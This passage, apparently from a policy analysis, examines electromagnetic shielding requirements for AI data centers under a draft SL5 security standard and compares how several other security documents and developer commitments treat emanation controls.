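| Rack attenuation | Highest possible leak per second | Time to leak the whole example file | Time if the file is ten times smaller | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
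|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 dB | 144 kilobits | 21 months | 64 days | 0.002 seconds |
| 80 dB | 1.4 kilobits | 176 years | 18 years | 0.2 seconds |
| 100 dB | 14 bits | 17,600 years | 1,760 years | 18 seconds |

For bulk theft, 80 dB of shielding looks like enough, and the last 20 dB only lengthen a wait that is already impractical. None of the three racks protects a key from a transmitter this strong, so the company still has to keep the transmitter out.

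The full specification makes more sense against a spy who only listens. Behind a 60 dB wall, the laptop attack would need about 66 million recordings, which would take about 180 years to collect from a lightly used HSM. Collecting them from an AI chip that used a key 10,000 times a second would take less than two hours, but a 100 dB wall would raise that to about two years. Both chip estimates assume that the chip leaks as badly as the laptop did and always uses the same key. Better chips or frequent key changes might make the reduced specification good enough.

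A reduced specification could also cover a narrower range of frequencies. Low frequencies are the hardest to shield, but the laptop's key leaked at around 2 MHz, so a rack that blocked only signals above, say, 30 MHz might let a similar leak through. A company worried mainly about bulk theft could more safely leave low frequencies unshielded, since a narrow low-frequency band can't carry much data.

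A signal must pass through the shielding of both the rack and the room to reach a listener outside the building, so the two attenuations add up. A 60 dB rack inside a 40 dB room weakens the signal by 100 dB, as much as a full-specification rack in an unshielded room. The stricter rack is therefore mainly useful against a receiver already in the room. The draft also guards against such a receiver by letting only people with the highest of five vetting levels enter a Red Zone unescorted and by requiring two of them to be there at all times.

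An enclave could need its own racks, its own room or its own building. Separate racks are the most flexible option, because the company can put enclave machines next to the ones that run experiments. However, each rack then has to block emanations itself. At 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 GPUs fill about 1,390 racks. If each rack has eight power cables, as in MIRI's example, the company would have to filter about 11,000 cables.

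A single shielded room needs roughly as much metal as individually shielded racks, since the racks' panels add up to about the same area as the walls, floor and ceiling of a large hall. But the builders could filter far fewer, larger power feeds where they enter the room. MIRI expects filters to be the most expensive part of its enclosure, so this could affect the cost more than the amount of steel does. However, one badly fitted door would weaken the protection of every machine in the room.

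A separate building costs the most to construct, because it needs its own power and cooling, and it keeps the company from moving GPUs between training and experiments as demand changes. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how far different Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression.

Self-accreditation affects the other three choices. In the draft, the company's chief security officer or a site manager approves the facility. This is quick and avoids costly rebuilding ordered by an outside inspector, but the company that pays for the shielding also decides whether it is enough. It could choose a lenient zone class and a reduced rack specification, then approve its own building. An honest official without the classified threat information could just as easily overspend. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private approval provides meaningful assurance.

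The task force is working on a more detailed version of the building rules. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop on AI data center security lists a talk by Luis Cosio, one of the draft's authors, on "AI705," an adaptation of ICD 705 that covers emanation protection for AI data centers.

### What other documents ask for

Four other recent documents on protecting AI data centers give emanations much less attention. The Foundation for American Innovation's survey, *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), looks for gaps in existing standards. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the July draft of NIST's SP 800-239, studies threats to the computers in these data centers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility for running trained models. Nevo's essay proposes a national sprint toward SL5.

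| Document | Position on emanation controls |
|---|---|
| Thiergart and colleagues | Required for every Red Zone, with extra shielding for enclave racks |
| Nevo | Government should fund research, testing and technology transfer |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Named as a gap, with no near-term recommendation in the executive summary |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Absent, with buildings left to a separate project |
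| RAND | Absent from the published summary |

The Foundation for American Innovation finds that data center standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified settings. For example, the emissions control in NIST's main catalog, SP 800-53, requires organizations to follow national policy for the category or classification of their information, which gives little guidance to a private company whose weights aren't classified. Consistent with RAND's scores, the foundation's near-term recommendations prioritize other measures, such as protecting the model copies saved during training and isolating the networks that administrators use to control the servers.

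It also recommends adapting an existing standard to AI instead of writing a new one. Thiergart and colleagues do this with SP 800-53. They add shielded racks to its control on purchasing contracts, and radio shielding to its control on emissions.

Guo and Tomlinson leave out buildings, power and cooling because a related project will cover them, so their omission of shielding is weak evidence of whether NIST considers it worthwhile. The side channels they mention are between customers who share hardware, or in the small chips that administrators use to manage servers remotely, and a metal room would not stop either. They suggest that some high-security sites limit how fast data can leave, but a developer could follow that advice and still have no guidance on signals that bypass the network.

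RAND's design relies on strict partitions, mathematically checked components and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. A diode controls what passes along a cable but doesn't block radio signals from the server next to it. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL5 includes SCIF-like protection, so a facility would need more than diodes to meet it fully.

The design also affects how early companies have to start. RAND says developers could build such facilities today with proven technology, if they accept fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. A company that needs SL5 only to run a finished model could perhaps do so in a small new building and leave its training halls unshielded. But this would not protect the model during training, and Thiergart and colleagues place training inside the enclave.

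Nevo is the most favorable of the four to emanation controls and lists TEMPEST attacks among the threats. Nevo's proposals include a government test center where specialists would try side-channel attacks on AI hardware, and research into defenses that work across a whole cluster. Nevo would also begin with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Tests like these would provide evidence that the SL5 draft lacks, such as how much a full rack of data-center GPUs leaks and how many decibels of shielding would be enough.

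### What developers have promised

None of these documents names an AI developer that has publicly committed to shielded rooms, TEMPEST countermeasures or any other emanation control. The SL5 draft comes closest to showing industry support. Its acknowledgments thank Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's top security officer, and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that the people thanked don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and a personal endorsement would not bind an employer.

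The written commitments that Nevo reviewed were far weaker than the draft. For models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2, two levels below the first level at which RAND asks for protection against side channels. Nevo found no commitment by OpenAI to any concrete security measure, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo reviewed the second version of each company's safety framework, and either company may have promised more since. A developer could also shield its rooms without announcing it, since a public description would help a spy look for gaps.
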